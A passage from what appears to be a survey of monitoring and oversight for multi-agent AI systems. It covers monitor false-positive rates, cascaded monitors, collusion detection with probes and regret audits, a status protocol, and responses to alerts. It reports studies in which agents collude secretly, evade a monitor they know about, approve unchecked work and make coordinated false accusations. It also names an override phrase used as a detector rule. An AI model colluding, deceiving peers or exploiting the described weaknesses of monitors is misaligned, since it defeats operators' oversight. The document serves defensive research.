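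GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor overall, so the rise from 87 to 98 percent on reward hacking doesn't necessarily reflect better models. METR has published only 7,179 of the transcripts, and the two tests may have used different transcripts. With around a hundred examples of reward hacking, chance could also move the result by several points.

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40 percent. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cases at a 5 percent false-positive rate would produce this ratio if 4 percent of transcripts contained misbehaviour. If 1 percent did, the same monitor would raise about six false alarms for each real catch.

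MALT's agents were all working on test problems, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents doing real work for users. They conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

It may seem odd that a monitor whose alerts are mostly false can give a good estimate of the base rate. But the estimate doesn't require anyone to know which alerts are false, only how many to expect. The share of transcripts that the monitor flags is

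share flagged = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

Solving this for b gives

b = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with 10,000 transcripts, the monitor flagged 593, or 5.93 percent. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 5 percent leaves 0.93 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.93, the true-positive rate of 0.98 minus the false-positive rate of 0.05, gives the correct base rate of 1 percent.

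The result is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. Suppose the operator believes the false-positive rate is 5 percent, but it is 6 percent on the operator's own transcripts. The monitor then flags 692 transcripts, and the formula gives a base rate of 2.1 percent, more than twice the true figure. If the false-positive rate is actually 4 percent, the formula gives a base rate slightly below zero.

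Measuring the false-positive rate this precisely takes a lot of labelled data. An estimate of 5 percent from MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. That alone would make an estimated base rate of 1 percent uncertain by about 1.4 points, so the operator could not rule out zero. Reading more unlabelled transcripts would not reduce this uncertainty. A monitor may also have a different false-positive rate on an operator's own agents, especially if they do a lot of legitimate work that looks suspicious, as Snowflake's do.

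Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore safest for misbehaviour that is fairly common. Operators can also use a monitor to track changes over time, because an error in the false-positive rate largely cancels out when they compare two months. If the share flagged rises from 6 to 8 percent, the base rate has risen by about 2 points, provided that the monitor and the agents' ordinary work have stayed the same. A new agent with unfamiliar habits could make the comparison unreliable by setting off more false alerts. This kind of tracking is one aim of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding-agent transcripts.

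Checking a random sample of the alerts partly avoids the problem. If people review 100 of the 593 alerts and confirm 17, they can estimate that about 100 of the 593 are real without knowing the false-positive rate. They still need another way to estimate how many cases the monitor missed.

### Alerts on messages between agents

Each MALT transcript records one agent at work. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) propose an oversight agent that reads the messages agents send one another and reports to a coordinator. They describe three basic positions for it, which operators can combine:

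- A sidecar runs beside one agent and checks what it sends and receives. It can block a message with little delay, but every agent needs its own.
- A proxy stands between the agents, so that every message passes through it. It can apply the same rules to all of them, but it slows the conversation and can become a single point of failure.
- A continuous listener receives a copy of every message. It has the broadest view and causes no delay, but it can raise an alert only after the other agents have received the message.

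The oversight agent's position affects how much harm a false positive does. A proxy that wrongly blocks a message interrupts legitimate work, while a listener that wrongly flags one mainly takes a reviewer's time, unless the coordinator acts on the alert automatically.

In the November 2026 revision of the paper, Gosmar and Dahl test a listener that combines three detectors. The first uses four rules to find suspicious phrases, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The second looks for patterns of behaviour, such as more than eight messages from one sender in ten seconds, repeated probing or messages of unusual length. The third, a language model, gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 for each of five kinds of attack. The model flags a message if the score for prompt injection, the planting of instructions to take over an agent, reaches 0.70 or any other score reaches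 0.50.

The researchers used Grok 4.7 to write 1,000 test messages, half of them attacks. They made the harmless half hard to tell from attacks by including quotations of attacks, authorised data exports and discussions of security flaws. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 messages and agreed with the intended label, attack or harmless, on at least 98. The table shows the results for the rules and for two small language models. The last column gives the result of the precision formula for a base rate of 1 percent.

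| Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | F1 on the test messages | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 26.0% | 10.0% | 0.38 | 3% |
| Gemma 4 12B alone | 83.8% | 11.4% | 0.86 | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B alone | 43.4% | 2.2% | 0.60 | 17% |

F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

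Gemma 4 has the highest F1 score here. It caught all 100 attempts to extract data, but only 68 of 100 messages involving false or unsupported claims. The rules caught 130 of the 180 easiest attacks and none of the 320 harder ones, partly because of how Gosmar and Dahl defined difficulty.

These F1 scores depend heavily on the even split between attacks and harmless messages. If only 1 percent of messages were attacks, F1 would be about 0.13 for Gemma 4 and 0.24 for Qwen3. Qwen3 would still miss more than half the attacks, but its alerts would be more than twice as likely as Gemma 4's to be correct. An F1 score from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector where attacks are rare.

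Some of the difference between the models came from how they used the scale. Qwen3 gave many attacks fairly high scores that fell just short of the original thresholds. Gosmar and Dahl split the messages into two halves, used one to choose new thresholds for each model, and tested them on the other. For Qwen3, they multiplied every threshold by 0.60, which lowered 0.70 to 0.42 and 0.50 to 0.30. On the second half, its true-positive rate rose from 40 to 69 percent, its false-positive rate from 1.6 to 4.1 percent, and its F1 from 0.56 to 0.80. Gemma 4's F1 hardly changed with its new thresholds.

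This kind of calibration takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but the operator should choose thresholds for the base rate of attacks it expects. At a base rate of 1 percent, Qwen3 would catch many more attacks with its new thresholds, but its precision would fall from about 20 to 15 percent.

Gosmar and Dahl did not test system-wide detection, such as finding agents that collude, although one of their main reasons for proposing a separate overseer is that it can see threats that no individual agent can. Almost all of their test messages stood alone. A smaller test, without the language model, used 100 longer conversations, half with attacks. The behaviour detector caught 40 of the 50 attacks but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless conversations. These included every one in which somebody had a legitimate reason to repeat a question, which the detector can't distinguish from probing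 because it counts messages but ignores what they say.

### Cascades and shared errors

The rules took less than 0.1 milliseconds per message on the laptop Gosmar and Dahl used, while Gemma 4 took about 9.5 seconds. A cascade saves time by using a fast filter for most cases and a stronger model for the rest.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain real cases, and the filter sends 98 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones to the stronger model. The stronger model then reads 98 real cases and 990 harmless ones, about a ninth of the total. If it flags 95 percent of the real cases it receives and 2 percent of the harmless ones, it raises about 93 real alerts and 20 false ones, a precision of 82 percent.

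The 2 percent is optimistic because the filter has already removed the transcripts that are easy to recognise as harmless, and the stronger model is most likely to misjudge the 990 that remain. If it flags 30 percent of them, it raises 297 false alerts, and precision falls to 24 percent. The stronger model also can't recover the two real cases that the filter dismissed, so operators usually set the filter's threshold low and let the stronger model reject false alerts.

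Gosmar and Dahl's results show how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of a second detector. They flagged a message whenever any of three detectors did. Adding the rules and the behaviour detector to Gemma 4 caught no more attacks and raised 27 more false alerts, because Gemma 4 had already caught every attack that the other two caught. If the detectors' misses had been unrelated, the addition would have raised the true-positive rate from 84 to about 89 percent. Qwen3 had missed more of the easy attacks, so the same addition caught 59 more attacks, but it also raised 47 more false alerts.

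The detectors also shared false alerts. The rules flagged 50 harmless messages and Gemma 4 flagged 57, with 23 in common. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about six. Quotations of attacks probably account for much of this overlap, since Gosmar and Dahl chose harmless messages that contained the phrases in the rules. Requiring both detectors to agree would therefore remove fewer false alerts than their separate rates suggest, and would limit detection to the 26 percent of attacks that the rules can find.

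Gosmar and Dahl also tried a cascade in which the two most precise rules could flag a message immediately and Gemma 4 judged the rest. It gave the same results as Gemma 4 alone and avoided 89 of the 1,000 calls. The saving was small because the rules could only confirm attacks. A filter that could safely dismiss harmless messages would save many more calls, since harmless messages are usually far more common.

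Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses such a filter in Watcher, its commercial monitor for coding agents. *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a cascade that checks each action before the agent can carry it out. Out of 10,000 actions in the company's own traffic, fixed rules would approve or deny about 5,500, for example by approving any action that only reads a file. A cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would score the rest for severity from 1 to 10 and pass about 600 to Claude Opus 4.7 for a final decision. Watcher would block fewer than 10.

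In Apollo's tests, Watcher blocked 92.9 percent of the actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and none of those with a severity of 1 to 3. It added an estimated 3 to 5 percent to the cost of running the agent and 6 to 8 percent to the time. A cheaper version with a weaker final model blocked 88.4 percent of the severe actions.

These figures are promising, but they come from Apollo, which sells the product, and three features of the tests probably inflate them. Apollo created the dangerous actions by inserting failures into real sessions, and artificial failures can be much easier to find than natural ones, as Duan and colleagues' results on failure attribution suggest. Apollo also used the same evaluations to choose the models and thresholds. Finally, the two headline rates leave out actions with a severity of 4 to 7, which include most of the difficult decisions.

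Apollo Research's Watcher can apply two thresholds to one score. In a sample configuration from the product's technical guide, *Watcher*, each command that an agent tries to run on a computer gets a score. Watcher sends commands that score 4 to 7 to a person. It automatically blocks those that score 8 or more and tells the agent why. This reserves the person's attention for the uncertain cases. Separate "trailing" monitors periodically review a longer stretch of the transcript for problems that no single action reveals, such as an agent drifting away from its task. They can use slower and more capable models because the agent doesn't wait for them.

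To reduce shared errors, Watcher lets customers choose models from different companies for different stages. Apollo has found that GPT models tend to be too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning. If this holds generally, a suspicious model is a good choice for the filter, because later stages can't correct its misses. The final stage needs a model that can recognise the filter's false alerts without accepting an agent's excuses.

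### The value of an alert

A threshold on a score does not account for how useful the alert would be to the person who receives it. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) tried to estimate that usefulness directly. At the research institute SRI International, they built assistants for people supervising either an Army operation with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles or a team of a handful of ground and air robots.

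Users would soon ignore an assistant that reported every possible problem. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 percent of alarms were false. They wanted their assistants to give only high-value alerts and to consider how busy the user was.

They divide alerts into eight categories:

- The team has broken a constraint in its plan, for example because a member is late or out of position.
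- An agent has broken a policy, which is a standing rule.
- A new opportunity has appeared.
- An adversary is active.
- The assistant predicts a broken constraint, an opportunity or adversarial activity.
- The assistant suggests a contingency plan.
- Part of the system has a fault.
- An event has occurred that the user asked to hear about.

The categories matter because their evidence differs in certainty, so a single threshold would make little sense. The Army team had precise positions for itself from satellite navigation, but its sensor information about an adversary was highly uncertain. The charger market would need a similar distinction, because a seller that breaks a published price cap leaves a definite record, whereas the oversight agent would have to infer price fixing from several sellers' behaviour.

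A simple rule expresses the trade-off between the value of the information and the cost of the interruption:

raise the alert if p × V > C

Here p is the probability that the problem is real, V is the harm the person could prevent by learning of it now, and C is the harm done by interrupting them. An alert is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than C / V.

Suppose it costs the market company 50 dollars to have someone check a group of sellers, and catching price fixing early would save customers 5,000 dollars. An alert is then worth raising if there is more than a 1 percent chance that it is real, so even alerts with a precision of 2 percent could be worth checking. If the sellers have already returned to their old prices, an immediate alert might save customers only 500 dollars, and the required probability rises to 10 percent. The cost C is higher when the reviewer is already dealing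 with something urgent, and it should include the risk that frequent false alarms will lead people to ignore real ones.

The rule applies to each alert separately, so a monitor's average precision can be misleading. Suppose that among the 593 alerts in the earlier example, 93 have a score of 10 and 80 of these are real. The other 500 have lower scores and include only 18 real cases, or 3.6 percent. If an alert needs at least a 5 percent chance of being real to justify the interruption, the operator should raise only the 93 that scored 10, even though the precision across all 593 is 17 percent. An operator can make this distinction only if the scores are reasonably calibrated, but METR's monitors gave almost every transcript a score at one end of the scale.

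Repeated alerts also lose value. If a vehicle falls further behind schedule, an assistant with a fixed threshold may report it every minute, even though the user learned most of what matters from the first message. Wilkins and colleagues found this to be a common problem when a single event keeps moving further from the plan in time, space or resources. In the charger market, an oversight agent could raise one alert about five matched price rises and update it instead of sending a new alert for each seller.

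Domain experts judged fewer than 10 percent of the assistants' alerts to be unwanted, which is a good result for a team of hundreds. Unlike precision, this measure counts accurate alerts that were unwanted, but it leaves out alerts the assistants failed to raise. Like Overseer, the assistants also had the team's plan and could trust its members' reports.

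## Warnings about the system as a whole

Most of the monitors described so far score one transcript or message at a time. A system-wide warning is an alert about a pattern across many agents, or an alert sent to the whole system. To raise such a warning, an oversight agent has to combine evidence from many records, and the warning has to reach everyone who needs it.

### Dangers that no single record shows

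Researchers have studied collusion more than other group dangers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) say a group colludes when an observer can record that its members have communicated, directly or indirectly, and that they all take an action the system's operator considers harmful. Watching another agent's past actions counts as communication, so the five charger sellers could meet this definition without exchanging a message. Rose and colleagues would ideally also require that the communication caused the harm, but checking this means replaying events without the communication.

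Errors can also spread through a group of agents. Suppose one planning agent wrongly writes that a supplier has closed, and four others copy this into their own plans. Each of the four records shows an agent relying on another agent's message, which is usually reasonable. Someone who reads all five may become more confident that the supplier has closed, although the five statements have a single source.

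Agents can show herd behaviour without communicating, because those that run on the same model may respond to the same news in the same way. If fifty shops' agents all order extra chargers from one wholesaler on Monday morning, each order is sensible, but the wholesaler runs out. A monitor that looks only for bad intentions or suspicious messages will miss the problem, because the records contain neither.

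### Combining scores into one risk value

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, describe a general procedure for monitoring a group:

1. In each round t, the monitor gives every agent i a score, s(i, t).
2. A function f combines all the scores so far into one risk value for the group, R(t) = f(all scores up to round t).
3. The monitor raises an alarm the first time R(t) passes a threshold.
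4. It names the agents it suspects.

The choice of f determines which patterns the monitor can find. The table compares two simple choices, the highest score and the mean, for five agents in one round. A score of 0 is average for an honest agent, and each point is one standard deviation. Each percentage is the chance that five honest agents would produce a value at least as high, if their scores are independent and normally distributed.

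| Situation | Scores | Highest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent misbehaves | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 (0.02%) | 0.8 (4%) |
| Two agents collude | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 (0.7%) | 1.2 (0.4%) |
| All five are slightly unusual | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 (29%) | 1.5 (0.04%) |

The highest score is best for finding one conspicuous agent, and the mean is best for finding a small change that affects every agent. In a larger group, a single agent's score barely changes the mean. If one agent out of 100 scored 4 and the rest scored 0, the mean would be 0.04, which is an ordinary value.

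A correlation measure checks whether agents' scores or actions rise and fall together, so it can find a pattern even when every agent's score is normal. It needs several rounds of data, and a shared cause can produce a misleading correlation, as in the charger market. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 among five agents to 4,950 among 100. Averaging over all those pairs would hide two colluders, while searching for the most correlated pair would often turn up a coincidence.

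Mohsin and Rahman also use a scan statistic, a method that other researchers first developed to find unusual regions on a map. For every possible group of suspects C, it compares the suspects' scores with everyone else's:

S(C) = (mean score inside C − mean score outside C) / √(1/size of C + 1/number of other agents)

The risk value is the largest S(C), and the group that produces it is the list of suspects. When two agents score 3 and three score 0, the two high scorers give 3.3. Either of them alone gives 2.0, and adding an honest agent to the pair gives 2.2, so the scan finds the right pair without knowing how many colluders to look for. For any given number of suspects, the top scorers give the largest S(C), so the monitor doesn't have to try every combination. However, if all five agents score 1.5, the scan gives 0, because there is no one left to compare them with. It would therefore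 be a poor choice for detecting herd behaviour or collusion among all the sellers in a market.

Nobody has found a single best function for combining scores, and Rose and colleagues explain why one probably doesn't exist. The monitor should use the highest score over time if agents collude rarely but conspicuously, and add the scores up if they collude constantly but leave only faint signs. Operators usually don't know in advance which kind of collusion they will face.

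### False alarms across many agents

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each honest agent in 1 percent of rounds, and the operator treats any flag as a warning about the group. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a round with n agents is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

If a monitor has a 1 percent chance of falsely flagging each honest agent in a round, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is about 5 percent for five agents. For 100 agents, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, so most rounds would produce a false alarm even if no agent misbehaved. To lower the chance for 100 agents to 1 percent, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01 percent per agent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a monitor is this accurate would take about 30,000 honest records with no false alarms.

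False alarms about similar agents are probably not independent. If 100 copies of one model read the same strange but harmless message, the monitor may flag many of them at once. In the extreme case where the monitor always flags all the copies together, only 1 percent of rounds contain a false alarm, but each one involves all 100 agents and looks like a conspiracy.

Setting the threshold directly on the group's risk value is better. Mohsin and Rahman run the monitor on honest groups and choose a threshold that only the desired share of those runs would exceed at any point. With 999 honest runs and a target of 1 percent, they would record the highest risk value in each run and use the 990th smallest as the threshold. This accounts for the number of agents, the number of rounds and any tendency to trigger together.

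The threshold is reliable only if later honest runs resemble the ones used to set it. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a monitor from committee discussions to code reviews, its false-positive rate rose from the intended 1 percent to 2.5 percent. When they moved one from code reviews to committee discussions, the rate rose to 4 percent. Correcting this requires new honest runs but no examples of collusion.

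### One central monitor or many

Watching every agent takes a lot of resources, so it would help to know when watching a few is enough. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied this question with simulated helicopter pilots, before the work on Overseer. In one mission, three helicopters were supposed to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land and wait while a scout continued towards the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the waypoint, so the attacker flew on behind the scout. In dozens of failures like this, in helicopter and robot soccer simulations, none of the agents noticed anything wrong. Human observers usually saw the problem quickly, in this case because one attacker had landed and the other hadn't.

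Kaminka and Tambe's monitor lists the plans that fit each agent's visible behaviour, chooses the combination in which the team members agree most, and reports a failure if they still disagree. Suppose the scout missed the waypoint, and its teammates, the attackers, have landed. The scout would keep flying low, exactly as it would if it had reached the waypoint and gone ahead on purpose. An attacker using this method would choose the combination in which everyone has reached the waypoint, and would detect no failure. The scout, however, knows it is still following its original route. It can see that the attackers have landed, which doesn't fit that plan, so it can detect the disagreement.

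A single central monitor has to watch every agent, and it still makes errors. It misses some failures if it favors interpretations of the team's behavior in which the members agree, and it raises false alarms if it alerts whenever any interpretation implies disagreement. Kaminka and Tambe's main result is a proof that a team can detect every disagreement without false alarms if its members monitor one another, each comparing its own plan with what it sees its teammates do. Each member needs only one guess about its teammates' plans, which can even be wrong, and has to watch only certain key agents.

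A monitor needs to watch only a few agents if their behaviour distinguishes the plans it might confuse. For example, if an attacker has landed, the team is no longer flying its route. The scout's low flight fits either plan, so a monitor that watched only the scout could not tell which one the team was following.

Detecting a disagreement is also easier than explaining it. In another case, the scout called the attackers forward, but its message never reached them. The scout detected that they were no longer following the same plan, but wrongly concluded that headquarters had ordered the attackers to halt.

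These guarantees apply to teams whose members share their plans and want to stay coordinated. If all three pilots agree to wait forever for an enemy that isn't there, the method detects no problem. In the charger market, the sellers' agreement is the problem, and a colluding seller has no reason to report its partners. Detecting such failures requires an outside standard for what the group should have done.

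### Auditing actions as well as messages

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, provide such a standard by using tasks in which they can calculate the value of every combination of choices. Teams of agents schedule meetings, divide up software work or transfer patients and resources between hospitals. After a run, the auditor calculates each agent's regret, which is how much better it could have done by changing only its own choice:

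regret = best result available to the agent, with the others' choices fixed − the result it got

coalition advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the suspected group

Suppose two suspected agents each score 9 out of a possible 10, and the other two each score 5 out of a possible 9. The suspects' mean regret is 1 and the others' is 4, so the coalition advantage is 3. Separately, the language model GPT-5.4 reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

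Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a private channel and tested 19 models. When they told the pair to maximise its joint reward, coalition advantage rose for 15 models compared with runs without the channel. The rating of the messages rose by at least one point for 15 models too. With only the ordinary cooperative instructions, coalition advantage still rose for 11 models, but the rating rose by at least one point for only two.

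Nakamura and colleagues describe most models as having a propensity to collude when they aren't instructed to. Eleven out of 19 models is weak evidence for this, because if the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 would go up about a third of the time. They also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate. In their example of a private message sent without instructions to collude, one agent claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which could be ordinary coordination.

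Neither messages nor actions alone are sufficient for detecting collusion. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then chose harmless actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages seemed innocent. Across models, the message and action measures had a weak negative correlation. An oversight agent that read only messages would raise false alarms about the first group and miss the second.

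The audit also showed that some agents deserve closer attention. In the hospital task, one agent controlled shared resources. When a coalition that included this agent tried to damage the team's results, overall regret was 0.16 to 0.30 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in ordinary runs. When the coalition contained only department agents, regret was 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and 0.07 with Kimi K2.

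Colosseum is better suited to testing models before deployment than to monitoring a live market, because the auditor must know the team's proper objective and which agents might form a coalition. The charger market has no agreed total score to maximise, and an auditor there would have to work out which agents are colluding.

### Looking for collusion in activations

Rose and colleagues instead look for collusion in the agents' activations. Their benchmark, NARCBench, contains discussions among four agents, two of which may have secret instructions to push the group towards a bad decision. The researchers train a linear probe to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. They then combine the probe's scores for the four agents, for example by taking the highest or by subtracting the mean of the lowest two from the mean of the highest two. Another method measures how similar the agents'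 activations are to one another, without using the probe's scores.

The researchers trained the probes only on committee discussions. On discussions in held-out subject areas, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four open models. On a blackjack game in which two players covertly shared information, the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given transcripts and examples of collusion, caught 11 of 20 colluding groups in that game.

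Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, including sabotage of code reviews and slanted news reports. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best method caught 38 percent of colluding groups. This part of the benchmark has only 36 honest runs, so 1 percent effectively means no false alarms, and the true false-positive rate could be considerably higher.

The probes performed worst when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a task based on other researchers' work, two agents reviewed each other's answers but couldn't send enough text for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. Three of the five probing methods did no better than chance at detecting this, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. An agent stated an intention to collude in only 2 of those 229 rounds, and Rose and colleagues aren't sure whether the rest were deliberate or poor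 judgement.

### What the probes detected

Mohsin and Rahman suspected that the high scores could come from probes detecting the instruction to collude, which every colluder in NARCBench had received and no honest agent had. They built a larger benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, in which some agents receive the instruction and refuse it. In the main experiments, every agent runs on the small open model Qwen3-14B.

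One of three problems found in earlier evaluations is their timing. NARCBench scores its committees after the vote, when the result may already reveal the collusion. A rule that flags any committee with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it can't detect collusion before the vote. The AUROC of language models that read the discussions fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote.

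The most serious problem is that these detectors seem to respond to the instruction to collude, whether or not the agent follows it. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe by NARCBench's method, it could not distinguish colluders from agents who had refused (AUROC 0.46). A re-creation of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained two more probes, one with refusers among the honest examples and one only on agents who had all received the same prompt and decided for themselves whether to join. The table compares the three probes before the vote.

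| Probe | Colluding groups caught at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC, colluders against refusers | The same, with the instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench's method | 6% | 0.46 | – |
| Refusers included in training | 86% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Trained on free decisions | 45% (best version) | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The second probe performs very well when the instruction is in the agents' context, but its performance drops when the researchers delete the instruction and score the same messages again. It also flagged 59 percent of the groups whose members had received the instruction but never acted on it. The probe trained on free decisions seems to detect part of the decision itself, but it misses more than half of the colluding groups. If 1 percent of groups colluded, only about 31 percent of its alerts would be correct.

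If a probe outperforms a monitor that reads text, the monitor isn't necessarily flawed, because the public discussion often contains little evidence. In 57 percent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a program that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

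Given these findings, NARCBench's AUROC of 1.00 on committees shows that a probe can recognise groups with secret instructions after the vote, but not that it can detect a decision to collude. The same doubt applies to the blackjack game and the other tasks, because the colluders there also had instructions, although Mohsin and Rahman did not retest those tasks. The weak results for agents without instructions are consistent with Mohsin and Rahman's explanation.

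A probe that detects secret instructions can still be useful, for example when an attacker has planted instructions that the operator can't see. Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to pursue the colluders' goal without any instruction in their prompts. The probe whose training data included refusers distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original threshold, it raised false alarms on 21 to 28 percent of the honest groups, so an operator would have to set a new threshold.

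Agents can make detection harder too. In a version of the experiment where the agents knew about the monitor and the colluders were told to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87 to 55 percent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

Both methods require access to every agent's activations. The company that runs the charger market would not have that access, because each shop chooses its own agent and many would use closed models. The company would have to rely on prices, messages and whatever records the shops agreed to share.

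### How a warning travels

After an oversight agent raises an alarm, other programs need a way to identify the agents it concerns. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for sharing this information. Agents and their overseers send short messages to a status server, which stores each agent's current state and immediately sends changes to dashboards, coordinators and other subscribers.

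The protocol describes an agent's state along five dimensions: whether it is running, how well it is working, the progress of its tasks, its turn in a conversation and any restrictions on it. For restrictions, an agent can be normal, sandboxed, quarantined, in violation of a policy or under review. If the oversight agent in the charger market wanted staff to examine seller B, its message could contain these fields, along with a version number and a unique identifier:

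| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| type | state_change | Identifies the kind of message |
| agentId | urn:agent:market:seller-b | Names the agent concerned |
| dimension | governance | Shows that the change is a restriction |
| from, to | normal, under-review | Gives the old and new states |
| source | guardrail | Shows what kind of sender made the claim |
| reason | matched-price-rises | Gives a short code for the cause |
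| seq, ts | 41, with the date and time | Puts the messages in order |

If seller B's agent then reports that its state is normal, the server still shows it as under review. A state set by an operator or a guardrail (a component that checks or restricts agents) overrides an agent's report about itself, so a monitored agent can't clear a warning by declaring that nothing is wrong.

Each agent commits to sending a signal at a fixed interval of 1 to 300 seconds. If the signal stops, the server marks the agent as unreachable, so a crash is noticed even if the agent doesn't report it. The server can also mark an agent as stalled if it keeps sending signals but makes no progress.

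A coordinator has to act on the status message, which doesn't stop an agent by itself. The coordinator might send work elsewhere or trip a circuit breaker, an automatic stop for part of the system. The protocol therefore fits well with the Sentinel Agents described earlier, whose alerts also go to a coordinator.

The format is less suitable for explaining a pattern across a group because each message concerns one agent, so a warning about all five sellers takes five messages. The protocol excludes prompts, replies and sensitive data to protect confidentiality. A strategy report explaining how the sellers' prices are connected would have to be sent separately. Gosmar and colleagues present the protocol as a draft for discussion, and no standards body has reviewed it.

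### Reports from other agents

The protocol also accepts reports from an agent's peers, which could be valuable because agents that work together may see private messages or plans that no overseer can read. But an operator can't count on peers to report what they see. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators found very few agents that even considered alerting people.

Peers can also make false reports, by mistake or on purpose. If 100 honest agents each wrongly accused a colleague in 1 percent of rounds, the operator would again receive at least one false report in about 63 percent of rounds. Colluders could accuse an honest agent that threatened to expose them.

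Requiring several reports before acting would reduce random mistakes but might not stop a coordinated accusation. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, several agents repeatedly and falsely told a team that the same colleague was unavailable all week. Belief in the claim usually rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents spreading it. A coordinator that only counted accusations could likewise accept a false one because several agents repeated it.

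The Agent Status Protocol records what kind of source made each claim, so a coordinator can treat a peer's accusation differently from an operator's decision. The coordinator still needs evidence that doesn't come from the accusers. Nakamura and colleagues found that checking agents' claims and auditing the private channel both reduced collusion significantly. In the charger market, if a seller claims that B proposed a price agreement, staff should look for the message in B's record before they restrict B.

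## Recommending and carrying out a response

The market company commits itself to very little by reading B's record. Suspending B's agent would cost one shop its sales, and halting all charger trading would cost every shop its charger sales. The table lists the main responses to an alert, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. Responses that are harder to undo generally need more authority.

| Response | Example in the charger market | What remains after undoing it | Authority needed |
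|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Staff check the wholesale price | Some lost staff time | Permission to send a message |
| Correct a message | Tell B's agent that it read an old wholesale price | Anything B did in the meantime | Access to the agents' messages |
| Roll back | Restore Monday's prices | Sales already made | Control of the stored state |
| Quarantine an agent | Suspend seller B | B's lost sales | Power over one account |
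| Halt the system | Stop all charger trading | Everyone's lost sales | Power over every account |
| Change the rules | Limit price rises to 5 percent a day | Habits the agents formed under the rule | Power to make rules for the market |

The order isn't strict. A one-hour suspension may do less lasting damage than a rollback that wipes out an afternoon of legitimate orders.

An oversight agent can recommend any of these responses or, if it has the authority, carry them out itself. If it recommends a price freeze, prices keep changing until somebody approves it, but if it freezes prices automatically, staff find out afterwards and can only reverse the freeze. A compromise is to give staff an hour to object before the freeze begins, which works only if somebody is on duty.

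A drastic response needs stronger evidence than a mild one. Suppose p is the probability that the alert is real, V is the harm that acting would prevent, and H is the harm that acting would do if the alert were false. Acting is worthwhile when

p × V > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (V + H)

If a freeze would save customers 5,000 dollars when the sellers are fixing prices and cost honest shops 2,000 dollars when they aren't, it is worthwhile only if the alert has at least a 29 percent chance of being real. In the earlier example, with the same 5,000 dollars at stake, asking someone to check was worthwhile at a 1 percent chance. An oversight agent that used one threshold for both actions would ask too rarely or freeze too often.

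### Correcting a message

A correction can stop an error before other agents build on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a checkpoint that divides each message into small claims and marks them green, yellow or red. If any claim is red, the checkpoint holds the message back and returns the rejected claims to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite them. After a limited number of attempts, the checkpoint removes the red claims and forwards any that are still yellow with a high-risk label, so a sender that keeps repeating an error can't hold up the group.

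This works only if the checkpoint can tell which claims are wrong. *OrchestraBench* (2026) inserted hidden errors into chains of agents and tested whether a language model that directed the work could correct them. The model recovered from 67 percent of the errors when it also received a trusted value from earlier in the chain, but from only 8 percent without that value, about the same as the simpler methods. The comparison used only 24 pairs of runs, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The Checker in the earlier example had a similar advantage, because it could compare the wrong wholesale price with the invoices.

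### Restarting a confused group

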